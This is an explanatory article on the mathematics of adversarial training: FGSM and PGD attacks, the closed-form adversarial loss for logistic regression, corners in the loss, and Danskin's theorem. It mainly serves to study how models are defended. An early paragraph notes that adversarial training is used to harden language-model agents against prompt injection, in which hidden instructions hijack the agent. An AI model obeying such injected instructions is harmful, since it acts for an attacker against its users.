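# Loss-landscape smoothness and gradient magnitude in adversarial training

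## What is adversarial training, and which gradients are at issue?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are on example data. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each example, within a fixed limit, to raise the loss as much as it can. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. The repeated search for a worst case takes computing time and changes the shape of the function that training minimizes. The loss can acquire corners where its slope jumps, and the slope can stay large late in training.

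Adversarial training developed in image classification, where *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) still calls it the de facto approach. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, counts it among three classes of defense that have held up against strong attacks. Developers now also use it to protect language models from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email hijack an AI agent. Google used it for Gemini 2.5 (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025), and OpenAI used it for its browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). For language models, the search for attacks runs over words instead of pixel values, which makes it slower and much harder (Chen, Peng and colleagues, *SecPO*, 2026).

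### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST collection of digits. The model misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's weight. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

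Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a weighted sum of those pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size a, shifting every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the sum by εan. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so shifting each by 0.25, a quarter of its range, moves the sum by 196a. Photographs have many more pixels, and much smaller shifts are enough to change the prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

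The budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by a specified norm. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any one color value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. It used the usual budgets: L∞ 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small color pictures in 10 and 100 classes), L∞ 4/255 for ImageNet photographs, and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the benchmark.

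Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimization problem, which most later work has adopted:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The clean loss, L(θ, x, y), is the loss at the original input. The adversarial loss, the quantity in brackets, is the largest loss over all perturbations within the budget. The search for it, with the model held fixed, is the inner maximization. This objective is attractive because a small enough adversarial loss guarantees that no perturbation of x within the budget fools the model.

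In practice, each training step finds a perturbed input x′ = x + δ for the current θ, then treats x′ as a constant and updates θ with an ordinary gradient step on L(θ, x′, y). Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum, supports this shortcut when the loss is continuously differentiable and x′ is the exact and only maximizer. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks do not meet these conditions, and relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

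### Two approximations of the worst case

No known method solves the inner maximization exactly for a network with a reasonable amount of computation. The approximation that takes the least computation replaces the loss near x with a linear estimate, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to x. Under an L∞ budget, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the best perturbation changes each one by ε in the direction of the sign of its entry in g. This raises the estimated loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along g and raises the estimated loss by ε‖g‖₂. The norm of g in each case is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation, so it is L1 for L∞ attacks and L2 for L2 attacks.

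The L∞ solution is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly for logistic regression, because the loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum. In a neural network, the gradient can change direction between x and the edge of the perturbation budget, so a single step based on the gradient at x can end far from the worst case.

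Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget and, for CIFAR-10, took 7 steps of 2 color levels under a budget of 8. Their trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell as the attack's search improved, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

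Running PGD for more steps does not guarantee that it finds the worst-case perturbation either. The loss as a function of the input has many local maxima, and the one PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the maxima were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, though isolated higher maxima might exist.

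Exact methods have since shown that PGD misses some adversarial examples. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. On one small MNIST network, at an L∞ budget of 0.4, PGD produced an error rate of 39.22%, while the true worst-case rate was 48.98%. On another, trained with PGD and tested at a budget of 0.1, the two rates were much closer, at 9.03% and 9.74%. PGD tended to fail on inputs where the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification was just within the budget.

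Such solvers can't handle large networks, but a stronger attack can still expose a gap. On the same 1,000 images, one ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) had 48.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Gaps of two to four points were common among the other classifiers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under a perfect attack, and the loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the adversarial loss.

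*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the loss on PGD examples in place of the true adversarial loss in all its experiments. A jump in the measured landscape may therefore come from the true maximum or from PGD landing on a different local maximum. A weak search can also undermine training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget fitted those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Researchers call this loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting when it happens suddenly during training.

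### The logistic loss and its slope

Most of the theory starts from a classifier with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. The margin m is the label times the model's score, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

Its first derivative is −s, where s = 1/(1 + e^m) is the logistic weight, and its second derivative is s(1 − s). A few values show how differently the loss and its two derivatives behave.

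| Margin m | Loss | Logistic weight s | Second derivative s(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The slope's magnitude is close to 1 for badly misclassified examples and close to 0 for confidently correct ones. The curvature is greatest at m = 0, the boundary between right and wrong, and decreases on both sides. The loss can therefore have low curvature where it is steep or where it is flat. The same function is also used outside image classification. Chen and colleagues train language models against prompt injection with a loss that is −log of the logistic function of a margin between a secure and an insecure response, so its slope is again −s.

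With more than two classes, the usual loss is softmax cross-entropy. If the model gives class j the score zⱼ and the correct class is y, this loss equals log(1 + Σ e^(zⱼ − z_y)), where the sum runs over the wrong classes. With two classes, the sum has one term, and the expression is the logistic loss at margin z_y minus the other score. With more classes, the total probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes replaces s. The inner maximization also gets harder, because the perturbation that most raises one wrong class's score may not be the one that most raises another's.

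### Loss against input, loss against parameters

For a linear model with score w·x, the chain rule gives two gradients that share the factor s and differ in everything else:

input gradient = −s·y·w  and  parameter gradient = −s·y·x

The input gradient measures how the loss changes as the attacker perturbs the input. To first order, an attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of this gradient, so a larger gradient means a more vulnerable model. The parameter gradient measures how the loss changes as the optimizer updates the parameters, with the data held fixed. Its magnitude sets the size of each update. Strong curvature limits how large a step can safely be, and at a corner the slope on one side is a poor guide to the slope on the other. Training can flatten the loss with respect to the inputs while sharpening it with respect to the parameters, or the reverse.

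A two-pixel example shows how the input and parameter gradients are related. Let w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, so that m = 2 and s = 0.119. With an L∞ budget of 0.25, FGSM moves x to (0.75, 1.25). The margin falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.25 × 4 = 1, which leaves a robust margin (the smallest margin within the budget) of 1, and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. Although the attack changes only the input, s rises to 0.269 and the length of the parameter gradient, which the optimizer uses, more than doubles from 0.17 to 0.39.

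Three terms describe the shape of either landscape. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v. For example, |w| is Lipschitz with constant 1 because its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The constant depends on which argument varies and which norm measures the change. The logistic loss of a linear model changes by at most ‖x‖₂ per unit of L2 change in the weights w, but by at most ‖w‖₁ per unit of L∞ change in the input x.

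A function is smooth if its gradient is Lipschitz. The logistic loss is smooth in m with constant 1/4. The function |w| is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Under L∞ attacks, the adversarial logistic loss contains ‖w‖₁, which introduces this corner. Liu and colleagues use "smooth" for a weaker property, a gradient that exists and varies continuously. The function |w|^1.5 is smooth in their sense but not in the stricter one, and |w| is smooth in neither.

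Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. It measures the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most. For example, the loss 5w₁² + ½w₂² has second derivatives 10 and 1, so its sharpness is 10. Sharpness interests people who train networks because, on a quadratic loss like this one, gradient descent with step size η diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

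In adversarial training, the worst perturbation depends on the parameters, so the definition must also specify whether to differentiate through it. Feng and Paudice follow the usual convention of holding the adversarial examples constant, because differentiating through the attack would take too much computation. In the two-pixel example, the largest eigenvalue of this fixed-example Hessian is s(1 − s)‖x‖₂², which is 0.21 at the original input and 0.42 at the perturbed one. The convention leaves out any curvature caused by the worst perturbation changing with the parameters. At a corner, where the worst perturbation switches abruptly, the fixed-example Hessian stays finite on both sides, so a training run can show low sharpness in this sense and still cross points where the gradient jumps.

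## What does the adversarial loss look like in logistic regression?

For logistic regression, the inner maximization has an exact solution, so the adversarial loss, its gradient and its curvature all have explicit formulas. They show where the loss has corners and why a larger perturbation budget tends to make the parameter gradient smaller near the start of training and larger once the weights have grown.

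### The closed form

A perturbation δ changes the margin from y w·x to y w·x + y w·δ. As δ ranges over the budget, w·δ takes every value between −ε‖w‖ and ε‖w‖. Here ‖w‖ without a subscript stands for the dual norm, which is ‖w‖₁ for L∞ attacks and ‖w‖₂ for L2 attacks. The robust margin is therefore y w·x − ε‖w‖. The logistic loss falls as the margin rises, so the smallest margin gives the largest loss:

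L_ε(w) = log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖))

*A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves that, for any norm, the worst perturbation is −εyu, where u is a subgradient of the dual norm at w. A subgradient generalizes the gradient to convex functions with corners. It equals the gradient where one exists, and at a corner it can be any slope between those on the two sides. For L2 attacks, u is w/‖w‖₂, the unit vector along the weights. For L∞ attacks, each entry of u is the sign of the corresponding weight, or any number from −1 to 1 if that weight is zero.

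Goodfellow and colleagues published the L∞ version in 2014 but left the label out of the perturbation. In their formula, the term ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss for examples labeled +1 and lowers it for examples labeled −1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor pointed out this asymmetry and corrected the formula in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018).

The derivation assumes that the score is linear in the input, that the loss decreases as the margin grows, and that the attacker may use any perturbation in the norm ball. If the score were not linear, how much a perturbation reduces the margin would depend on x as well as w, and ε‖w‖ would no longer give the largest reduction.

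Any loss that never increases with the margin, not only the logistic loss, gives the same result, with the margin replaced by the robust margin. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) justifies the L2 formula by noting that the logistic loss is convex and strictly decreasing, but for classification it is enough that the loss never increases with the margin. Convexity matters when the loss can rise in either direction, as in regression. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) states the general theorem that, for a convex loss, the worst score is always one of the two extremes, w·x + ε‖w‖ or w·x − ε‖w‖. A squared error (y − w·x)² then becomes (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

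Image attacks often break the remaining condition because they clip the altered image to valid pixel values, so a fully black or white pixel can move in only one direction. If rⱼ is how far pixel j can move in the harmful direction, up to a maximum of ε, the margin falls by the sum of |wⱼ|rⱼ instead of ε‖w‖₁. The formula then overestimates the attack's effect by an amount that differs from image to image. The error is considerable for MNIST, whose images Goodfellow and colleagues describe as essentially binary.

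The closed form also makes the loss easier to average over data. When each class is Gaussian, the score w·x is Gaussian within each class too. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* uses this to replace an average over high-dimensional inputs with an average over a single random number. The expected adversarial loss then depends on w only through ‖w‖₂ and the mean and variance of the score in each class.

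### A penalty inside the loss

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 regularization, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small. But adversarial training subtracts the term from the margin, before applying the logistic function. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the penalty can therefore fade. Once the model is confident enough that the loss is nearly flat, reducing the margin by ε‖w‖₁ barely increases the loss, whereas an L1 penalty still adds its full amount.

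Galloway and colleagues objected that this happens only when the model stays confident under attack. For examples with a very negative robust margin, the logistic loss is close to a straight line of slope −1, and the adversarial loss is approximately −y w·x + ε‖w‖₁. In that range, adversarial training has the same effect as L1 regularization. Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s with FGSM at ε = 0.25 and found that the loss stayed in its linear range for much of training. The resulting model classified about 96% of clean test images correctly and about 71% under the same attack, while an ordinary model classified 1% correctly under that attack. But the 29% of test images that the adversarially trained model misclassified under attack have a negative robust margin and a logistic weight above one half, so the penalty is still at more than half strength for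 them.

For L2 attacks, Galloway and colleagues also interpret the robust margin geometrically. If d is the distance from x to the decision boundary, counted as negative when the model misclassifies x, the robust margin equals ‖w‖₂(d − ε). The attack reduces each example's signed distance by ε, and ‖w‖₂ scales the result. If d exceeds ε, larger weights drive the loss on that example toward zero. If d is smaller than ε, larger weights increase the loss without limit, even if the model classifies the clean input correctly.

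### How the budget changes the gradient

Differentiating the closed form gives the parameter gradient:

∇L_ε(w) = s·v,  with  v = −yx + εu

The logistic weight s is now evaluated at the robust margin. The vector v is −y·x′, where x′ = x − εyu is the adversarial example, so the gradient is −s·y·x′, the ordinary gradient with x′ in place of x. Treating x′ as a constant when differentiating therefore gives the exact gradient, as long as x′ is the only worst-case example. This condition holds for L2 attacks when w is nonzero and for L∞ attacks when every weight is nonzero.

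A larger budget lowers the robust margin, which always raises s. It also moves x′, which usually shortens v at first, because an attack on a correctly classified example cancels part of the input that the model relies on.

If an L∞ attack perturbs x = (2, 1) with y = 1, and the two weights are equal and positive, then u = (1, 1). The vector v is (−2, −1) with no attack, (−1.5, −0.5) at ε = 0.5 and (−1, 0) at ε = 1.

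| Weights w | Budget ε | Robust margin | Logistic weight s | Length of v | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.426 | 2.236 | 0.952 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 1.581 | 0.712 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 1.000 | 0.475 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0.047 | 2.236 | 0.106 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.119 | 1.581 | 0.188 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 |

With small weights, the attack hardly changes the margin, so s stays near one half and the shorter v halves the gradient norm. With both weights at 1, s grows almost sixfold, which outweighs the shortening of v, and the gradient norm rises from 0.106 to 0.269. The norm is the same at ε = 0 and ε = 1 when both weights are about 0.54.

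The gap widens as the weights grow. At w = (5, 5), the gradient norm is 0.0000007 without an attack and 0.0067 at ε = 1, about 10,000 times as large. The model classifies the example correctly in both cases, but the attack reduces the margin from 15, where the loss is almost flat, to 5.

The same trade-off holds for other inputs and norms. As ε increases, the relative rate of change of the gradient norm is

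(1 − s)‖w‖ + u·v/‖v‖₂²

The first term comes from s and is proportional to the size of the weights. The second comes from the length of v, and for a correctly classified example it starts out negative. Near w = 0 the first term vanishes, so the budget shrinks the gradient. Once the weights are large enough, the first term dominates. Liu and colleagues measured a similar pattern in neural networks, where larger budgets led to smaller gradients early in training and larger ones at the end.

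These gradients are for a single example. At a minimum of the average loss, they cancel across examples, but each can still be large. A perturbation budget ε can cause this even when a linear model separates the data perfectly. If some examples lie closer to the boundary than ε, their logistic weights stay above one half no matter how long training runs, and an optimizer that uses small batches keeps getting large gradients that point in different directions.

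### The two sources of curvature

Both factors of the gradient s·v depend on w. Moving the weights changes s, because the margin changes, and it can also change v, because the worst perturbation changes. The product rule gives one term for each in the Hessian:

∇²L_ε(w) = s(1 − s)·vvᵀ + s·ε·∇²‖w‖

*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) derives the same expression for L2 attacks. The matrix vvᵀ has curvature only along v, where its eigenvalue is ‖v‖₂². Since v is −y times the adversarial example, s(1 − s)vvᵀ is exactly the fixed-example Hessian. The fixed-example Hessian leaves out the term sε∇²‖w‖, which is never negative in any direction because norms are convex. For logistic regression, the fixed-example Hessian can therefore understate the curvature but cannot overstate it.

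In the fixed-example term, a larger budget again has mixed effects. The factor s(1 − s) peaks at a robust margin of zero, so it rises as the attack pushes a confident example toward the boundary and falls if the attack pushes the example well past it, while v gets shorter. In the L∞ example with w = (1, 1), the largest eigenvalue is 0.226 with no attack, 0.262 at ε = 0.5 and 0.197 at ε = 1, so sharpness need not increase with the budget, even in a two-weight model. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) also works from the Hessian of this loss, and theorems that sharpness increases with the budget need further assumptions.

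The other term depends strongly on the type of attack. Under L2 attacks, the worst perturbation points along w and turns as w turns. The matrix ∇²‖w‖₂ is zero along w, since lengthening the weights does not turn them, and 1/‖w‖₂ in every perpendicular direction. The turning therefore adds curvature of sε/‖w‖₂ in those directions, and this grows without limit as the weights shrink. On the same input with ε = 0.5, it adds 0.03 at w = (1, 1), 1.57 at w = (0.1, 0.1) and 17.5 at w = (0.01, 0.01). The largest eigenvalue of the fixed-example term is 0.26 at the first point and about 0.8 at the other two, so the usual measurement would miss most of the curvature near the origin.

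Under L∞ attacks, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. As long as no weight changes sign, ∇²‖w‖₁ is zero, and the Hessian computed with the adversarial example held fixed is the full Hessian. The extra curvature is all at the corners in the loss where a weight changes sign.

### Where the corners are

For L2 attacks, the loss has a corner only at w = 0, where ‖w‖₂ comes to a point like the tip of a cone and no perturbation direction is worse than another. For L∞ attacks, it has a corner wherever any weight is zero. With two weights, these corners form a crease along each axis. A model for MNIST images has 784 weights, one per pixel, so the corners form 784 surfaces, which divide the weight space into regions where no weight changes sign.

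When wⱼ passes from negative to positive, the derivative of the loss with respect to wⱼ jumps by 2εs, from s(−yxⱼ − ε) to s(−yxⱼ + ε). In the earlier example with x = (2, 1) and y = 1, if w = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, the robust margin is 1.5 and s is 0.182. The slope in the second weight is −0.274 just below zero and −0.091 just above it. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weight past the corner at zero, but more slowly. At ε = 1.5, the slopes are −0.944 and +0.189, so the loss in that direction is lowest when the second weight is exactly zero.

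The switch happens when ε exceeds 1, the size of the second input coordinate, because the attacker can then reverse that coordinate's sign. Over a whole dataset, the corresponding quantity is the average of y·xⱼ, with each example counted in proportion to its logistic weight. If the absolute value of this average is at most ε, the optimal weight for coordinate j is zero, given the other weights. L∞ adversarial training therefore discards weakly informative inputs, much as L1 regularization does. Galloway and colleagues saw this in their MNIST model, which had few nonzero weights left by late in training.

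The corners for all examples fall in the same places, where a model weight is zero, so averaging over a dataset does not smooth them out. At each corner, the gradient of the average loss jumps by 2ε times the average logistic weight. This jump shrinks if the model comes to classify the data correctly and confidently under attack, and stays large otherwise.

*Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds on how smooth the adversarial loss is, using "smooth" in the strict sense. Suppose the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most C per unit change in the weights and at most D per unit change in the input. Under L2 attacks, the adversarial loss is smooth with constant C + εD/r wherever ‖w‖₂ is at least r > 0. The term εD/r appears because the worst perturbation turns as the weights change. Under L∞ attacks, the loss is smooth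 with constant C inside any region where no weight changes sign, but no constant works across a boundary between regions, because an arbitrarily small change in one weight can move the adversarial example from one corner of the L∞ box to the next, a distance of 2ε.

The L2 corner is easy to avoid in practice. Hayes and colleagues assume that some linear classifier separates the data by a margin larger than the budget, and they start gradient descent at w = 0. The first step leaves the origin, and every later step adds to the component of w along the separating direction, so the weights never return to the origin. L∞ creases are harder to avoid because the weights must cross one whenever any of them changes sign.

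An implementation must also specify a gradient at the corner itself. Feng and Paudice set the entry of u to zero wherever a weight is zero, as does the software library PyTorch. The first step of training from w = 0 therefore does not depend on the budget. With u = 0 and s = 1/2, the gradient is −yx/2, the same as in ordinary training.

For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues remove the corners from the objective by replacing the penalty with an extra variable t. They minimize the average of log(1 + exp(−y w·x + t)), up to a scaling of t, subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖. At the optimum t equals ε‖w‖, so the solution is unchanged. The objective is now smooth in w and t together, and the corner remains only in the boundary of the permitted region. After each gradient step, an exact formula or a short sorting procedure returns the variables to that region.

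### When the budget is larger than the data

Liu and colleagues illustrate the corner at the origin using a model with one weight, w, and one input, x = 1, labeled −1. The adversarial loss is log(1 + exp(w + ε|w|)), and any negative w classifies the clean input correctly.

| Budget ε | Slope just left of w = 0 | Slope just right of w = 0 | Loss at w = −2 | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.127 | as negative as possible |
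| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.371 | as negative as possible |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.913 | 0 |

At w = 0 the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for any budget ε. At ε = 0.6 the loss has a corner at zero but still falls toward the left, so training can reduce it. At ε = 1.2 the loss rises in both directions from zero. The attacker can now move the input from 1 to −0.2. Because the model only multiplies its input by w, any nonzero w gives those two points opposite labels and misclassifies one of them. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, where the model ignores the input.

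Liu and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers with three or more classes. Such a model has a weight vector for each class, and these vectors form a matrix W. The adversarial loss has no simple closed form in this case, but it is still convex in W. Their theorem concerns the directions in which no multiple of W has a lower adversarial loss than W = 0. The set of these directions never shrinks as ε increases, and it contains every direction once ε is large enough. W = 0 is then optimal, and the model gives all classes equal probability for every input.

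The first half of the theorem follows because a larger budget can only raise the loss at a given W, while the loss at W = 0 is always log K. The paper's proof of the second half uses a threshold that depends on W and grows without limit as W shrinks toward zero, so it does not give a single budget that works for all W. A simpler proof sets ε to at least the norm of x. The attacker can then replace the input with the zero vector, on which every linear model without constant terms has a loss of exactly log K, so no W can do better than W = 0. For a whole dataset, it is enough that ε is at least the largest input norm.

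In two-class logistic regression, the closed form gives the exact threshold, which can be much lower. At w = 0 every example has s = 1/2, so the average gradient is half of −a + εu, where a is the average of y·x over the dataset. Since u can be any vector of norm at most 1 in the attack's norm, some choice of u makes the gradient zero exactly when a has norm at most ε in that same norm. Because the loss is convex, w = 0 is then optimal. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves a similar result for squared error, where zero weights are optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, with the inputs as the rows of X. When the labels are +1 and −1, the two thresholds are equal.

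If the score also includes a constant term, the same calculation shows that a constant classifier is optimal exactly when ε is at least half the distance between the two classes' average inputs, measured in the attack's norm. With pixel values between 0 and 1, two average images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.5 is always enough to make a constant classifier optimal among linear classifiers. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' experiments on MNIST 3s and 7s, where training produced a usable classifier at ε = 0.25 but failed at ε = 0.5.

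## Why can the parameter gradient of a network jump or stay large?

There is no formula for the worst input perturbation to a neural network, so the corners in its adversarial loss are harder to find than those of logistic regression. The theory relies on general results about functions defined by a maximum. It mostly assumes that the clean loss is smooth in the parameters, so any jump in the gradient must come from the attack.

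### What Danskin's theorem gives

Let L_ε(θ) be the adversarial loss of one example. Danskin's theorem requires L to be differentiable in θ for each δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in θ and δ together. The adversarial loss then has a slope in every direction h:

slope of L_ε at θ along h = max over worst-case δ of h·∇_θL(θ, x + δ, y)

This one-sided slope is the rate at which L_ε changes as the parameters leave θ in the direction h. The maximum is only over the perturbations that attain the largest loss at θ. If there is just one, the slope is h·∇_θL for every h, so L_ε is differentiable and its gradient is the ordinary gradient at the adversarial example. The worst perturbation also moves as θ changes, but a small movement adds nothing to first order because the loss is already at its maximum over δ.

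If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the slope of the adversarial loss along h is the largest that any of them gives. The slopes along h and −h then need not cancel, but their sum is never negative, so the slope jumps upward when θ crosses a corner in the loss. A corner is therefore never a local maximum along h. It is a local minimum if the slope changes from negative to positive. If the slope has the same sign on both sides, the loss only becomes steeper or shallower there.

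### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem, but their proof has an error. The corollary is that a step against the gradient at whichever worst-case perturbation the attack finds lowers the adversarial loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. To prove it, they set h equal to the gradient g. The theorem then gives a slope of at least ‖g‖², which is positive, so the loss rises along g. They concluded that the loss falls along −g, but a positive one-sided slope along g does not imply a negative one along −g.

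Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved the corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, teaches a very simple case in *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ attains this maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the corollary implies that |θ| should fall as θ moves below zero, but it rises.

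Since θ = 0 is the minimum of |θ|, no direction could have lowered |θ|. The corollary also fails at points where the loss can still fall. One such point is w = (1, 0) in the logistic regression example with x = (2, 1), y = 1 and an L∞ budget of 1.5. The second weight is zero, so the perturbations (−1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5) both maximize the loss. Their parameter gradients are (−0.189, 0.189) and (−0.189, −0.944). If the attack returns (−1.5, 1.5), a gradient step of size η changes the weights to (1 + 0.189η, 0.944η), and the robust margin falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.378η. The loss therefore rises for every step size, as Latorre and colleagues found in their own counterexample.

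A weighted average of the two gradients, with weights 5/6 and 1/6, is (−0.189, 0). A step against this average leaves the second weight at zero and lowers the loss. Latorre and colleagues built a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi computes several adversarial examples and searches for the weighted average of their gradients that is closest to the direction of steepest descent. The set of tied perturbations can be infinite, so a finite sample only approximates that direction.

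On CIFAR-10, DDi increased robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports these early gains in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalization, a layer that rescales the values inside a network. PGD did better in networks with batch normalization and ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Latorre and colleagues wrote that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher tells students that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

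One likely reason is that exact ties are rare. The adversarial loss is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable at almost every point. Where it is differentiable, all tied perturbations must give the same gradient, so an exact attack gives the correct gradient.

Near ties may be common, though. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, compared perturbations that an attack had reached from different starting points. The perturbations were well apart, but their losses clustered around one value far above the clean loss. Cevher concludes that optimized perturbations are typically not unique. Similar losses suggest that a corner is close, even if they are not exactly equal. If the losses of two perturbations differ by a and their parameter gradients differ by a vector of length b, a parameter change of about a/b in the right direction makes them tie. A longer step can cross the corner,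 beyond which the old gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes. For example, if the loss is |θ| and θ = 0.01, a step of 0.1 ends at −0.09 and makes the loss nine times as large, although a small enough step would have lowered it.

### When the attack is approximate

Danskin's theorem also requires the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to PGD, although training seems to work. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version that also covers losses that are themselves not differentiable everywhere. The paper warns that a clearly suboptimal perturbation can produce a zero gradient and stop training.

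This can happen even with one positive weight w, an input x = 1 labeled +1 and a budget of 1.5. The worst input is −0.5, and its gradient of 0.5s moves the weight toward zero, the best value for a budget this large. If the attack stops early at an input of 0, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change.

Mądry and colleagues defended PGD by considering a smaller set of perturbations around the local maximum it finds. That local maximum is the true maximum within the smaller set, so a gradient step lowers the worst loss over that set. But this worst loss is only a lower bound on the adversarial loss, so a step can lower it without lowering the adversarial loss. The set also changes if PGD reaches a different local maximum at the next step.

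They also argued that training will never encounter the points where a ReLU network is not differentiable, because those points fill no volume in parameter space. Many ties also fill no volume. But training moves in finite steps, so it can cross non-differentiable points many times without ever landing on one.

### How far the gradient can change

Liu and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient without needing to know where the corners are. They assume three constants for the clean loss. Per unit change in the parameters, the loss changes by at most K and its parameter gradient by at most C. Per unit change in the input, measured in the attack's norm, the parameter gradient changes by at most D. Their Proposition 2 states that, for any θ₁ and θ₂,

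|L_ε(θ₁) − L_ε(θ₂)| ≤ K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εD

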